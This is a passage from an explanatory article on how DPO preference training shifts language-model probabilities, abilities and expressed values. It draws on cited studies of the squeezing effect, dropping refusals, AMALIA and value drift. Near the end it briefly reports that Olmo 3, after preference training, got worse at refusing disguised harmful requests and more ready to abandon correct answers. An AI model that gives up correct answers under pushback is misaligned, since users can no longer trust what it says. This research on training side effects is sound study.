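Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. In this invented example, $\eta=1$.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 80% | +0.80 | 89.3% |
| Chosen token | 12% | +0.12 | 6.8% |
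| Another token | 7% | +0.07 | 3.8% |
| Rejected token | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token had less than one percentage point of probability to lose, so most of the top token's gain came from the other two tokens. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, which is common with off-policy pairs because another model wrote them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect grows late in DPO, as training makes the rejected answers less and less likely.

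The example leaves out the push towards the chosen token. If both tokens followed the same text and the model could set each score freely, that push would cancel the side effects and the chosen token would become more likely. In longer answers, the two texts soon diverge, so the pushes act on different predictions and affect each other only through shared parameters.

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO, the average log-probability fell for the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both. To see where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers. The combined log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. A model that puts this much probability on its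 most likely tokens may start to repeat phrases.

Their remedy was to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one with ordinary SFT, with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

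Squeezing alone does not explain the one-token experiments, because both answers follow the same prompt and the side effects should cancel. Razin and colleagues explain these results through the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

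Suppose the token vectors are $(-1,0)$ for "No", $(-2,1)$ for "Never" and $(1,0)$ for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1,-1)$. A step of that size changes the scores by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the probabilities started at 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" falls to 53%, "Never" falls to 0.4% and "Yes" rises to 46%. The step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but the probability that both lose goes to "Yes".

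This suggests that pairs with very similar answers are the most dangerous. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score computed from the model's internal vectors, where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Similarity between the answers in a pair may also explain why pairs from two strong Qwen models made Tülu worse.

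*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and the initial SFT stage. The decline seems to persist once it starts. In one set of runs in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. With the paper's modified loss, which pulls such answers back towards the reference model, the figure was 4.21%.

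### The preference margin as a guide to ability

Keeping the probability of the chosen answers steady does not necessarily prevent other losses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks about company filings, using DPO with an added SFT term on the chosen answers. In most of the pairs, the chosen answer was long and analytical, and the rejected answer was shortened, with dates and figures removed. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before. More than 96% of the growth in the preference margin ($u$ in the DPO loss) came from making the rejected answers less likely.

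The loss of accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Over eight runs, it was 0.55 points for extracting details from a filing, 3.5 points for writing a structured command and 30 points for sorting questions into five categories. The sorting task requires a bare label, which is very different from the long prose in the chosen answers. Yuan treats this difference as only a possible explanation for the larger drop, because the experiment has just three tasks and no run without the SFT term.

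Some apparent losses came from the scoring. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% with exact matching, but 98.8% when "1" counted as a match for "Item 1".

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, January 2026) reports a case in which models with larger preference margins did worse on logic questions. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.1. For Llama 2, the correlation between the final preference margin and performance on logic questions was −0.91, so a developer who chose the $\beta$ with the largest margin would have tended to pick the worst setting for logic.

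The logic score behind this correlation compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer on only three questions. Llama 2 did badly on them throughout, and Pollanen describes its logic performance as frozen across the settings, so the correlation reflects small changes in a consistently poor score. For Mistral 7B, the same correlation was +0.27. The study also used models from 2023 and early 2024 and trained them for 200 steps from base models without SFT, so it provides little evidence about the usual recipe, in which preference training follows SFT.

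Pollanen also found that a run at $\beta=0.02$ followed by one at 0.01 left Mistral worse at logic than a single run at 0.01 did. Pollanen interprets this as lasting damage from the higher setting, but the two-stage run was also twice as long. Pollanen also treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure, the reverse of its role in the KL-regularised objective. Park and colleagues' results fit the role $\beta$ has in that objective, since their models wrote longer answers when $\beta$ was smaller.

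### Losses in a full recipe

In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter open model for European Portuguese. Their first recipe used 200,000 prompts from the SFT data. The SFT model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. Overall performance rose, but mathematics and instruction following declined, so the team changed its data. They suspected that the reward model favoured answers that did not strictly follow the instructions.

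They then built pairs differently for each skill. For many of the instruction-following prompts, they used the original demonstration as the chosen answer and the SFT model's answer as the rejected one. For mathematics, pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B worked best. They also added public preference sets and more Portuguese data, for a total of 478,000 pairs.

| Benchmark (Portuguese versions) | After SFT | After the final DPO recipe |
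|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 52.4 |
| BigBench-Hard | 50.3 | 47.3 |
| MMLU | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 63.5 |
| National school exams | 63.1 | 68.4 |

The final model followed instructions better than the SFT model but was still 6.4 points worse at mathematics. GSM8K and BigBench-Hard both require an exact match, so changes in answer format could account for part of those losses. Most of the gains in the table are on tests with fixed answers, where a judge's bias toward long answers cannot inflate the score. Olmo 3 had a similar mixture of gains and losses, getting worse on IFEval and at refusing disguised harmful requests.

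Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied. Pollanen cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces diversity. Kirk and colleagues also found that it generalises better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs. The squeezing effect is one possible explanation for the loss of diversity under DPO, because it moves probability towards answers that were already likely.

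Less variety can harm creative writing or brainstorming, where users may want several different answers. It does not necessarily mean that a model can solve fewer problems, as Olmo 3's repeated attempts at AIME showed.

### Does preference training change a model's values?

The SFT data seem to set most of the opinions a model expresses, but preference training can still shift them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

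SFT changed the answers early, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, and that probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Each time, the model shifted toward the most common stance in its training data, which was neutral in 72% of the relevant WildChat examples and supportive in 67% of those in Alpaca. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach political opinions.

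Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, another common preference set, and concluded that this caused little or no further change, though their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform. The table shows the change in the probability of supportive and neutral answers, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5 | +7, −13 | +11, −10 |
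| Immigration | +11, −10 | +2, −12 | +18, −17 |
| Climate change | +20, −18 | +1, −10 | +27, −24 |

A 27-point shift is larger than the 15-point change from SFT on Alpaca, though the topics differ. All three methods also made neutral answers less common on every topic. "Mostly keeps" would describe these results better than "does not change", and DPO fits it best.

The researchers suspected that ordinary preference pairs changed values so little because the two answers usually took the same position and differed in style. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on pairs that always preferred the same side. When the pairs preferred support for immigration, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a supportive answer by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15 points, and PPO left it unchanged. When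 the pairs preferred opposition, which the SFT model had rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward it.

DPO can therefore override some of what SFT taught when the pairs consistently favour one position. This may also apply to safety, since AMALIA's preference data included pairs about harmful requests, and DPO cut the success rate of attacks by more than half on all three safety tests. DPO can still cause unintended changes when the pairs lack political contrast, as it did with Olmo 3, which became more ready to abandon correct answers.
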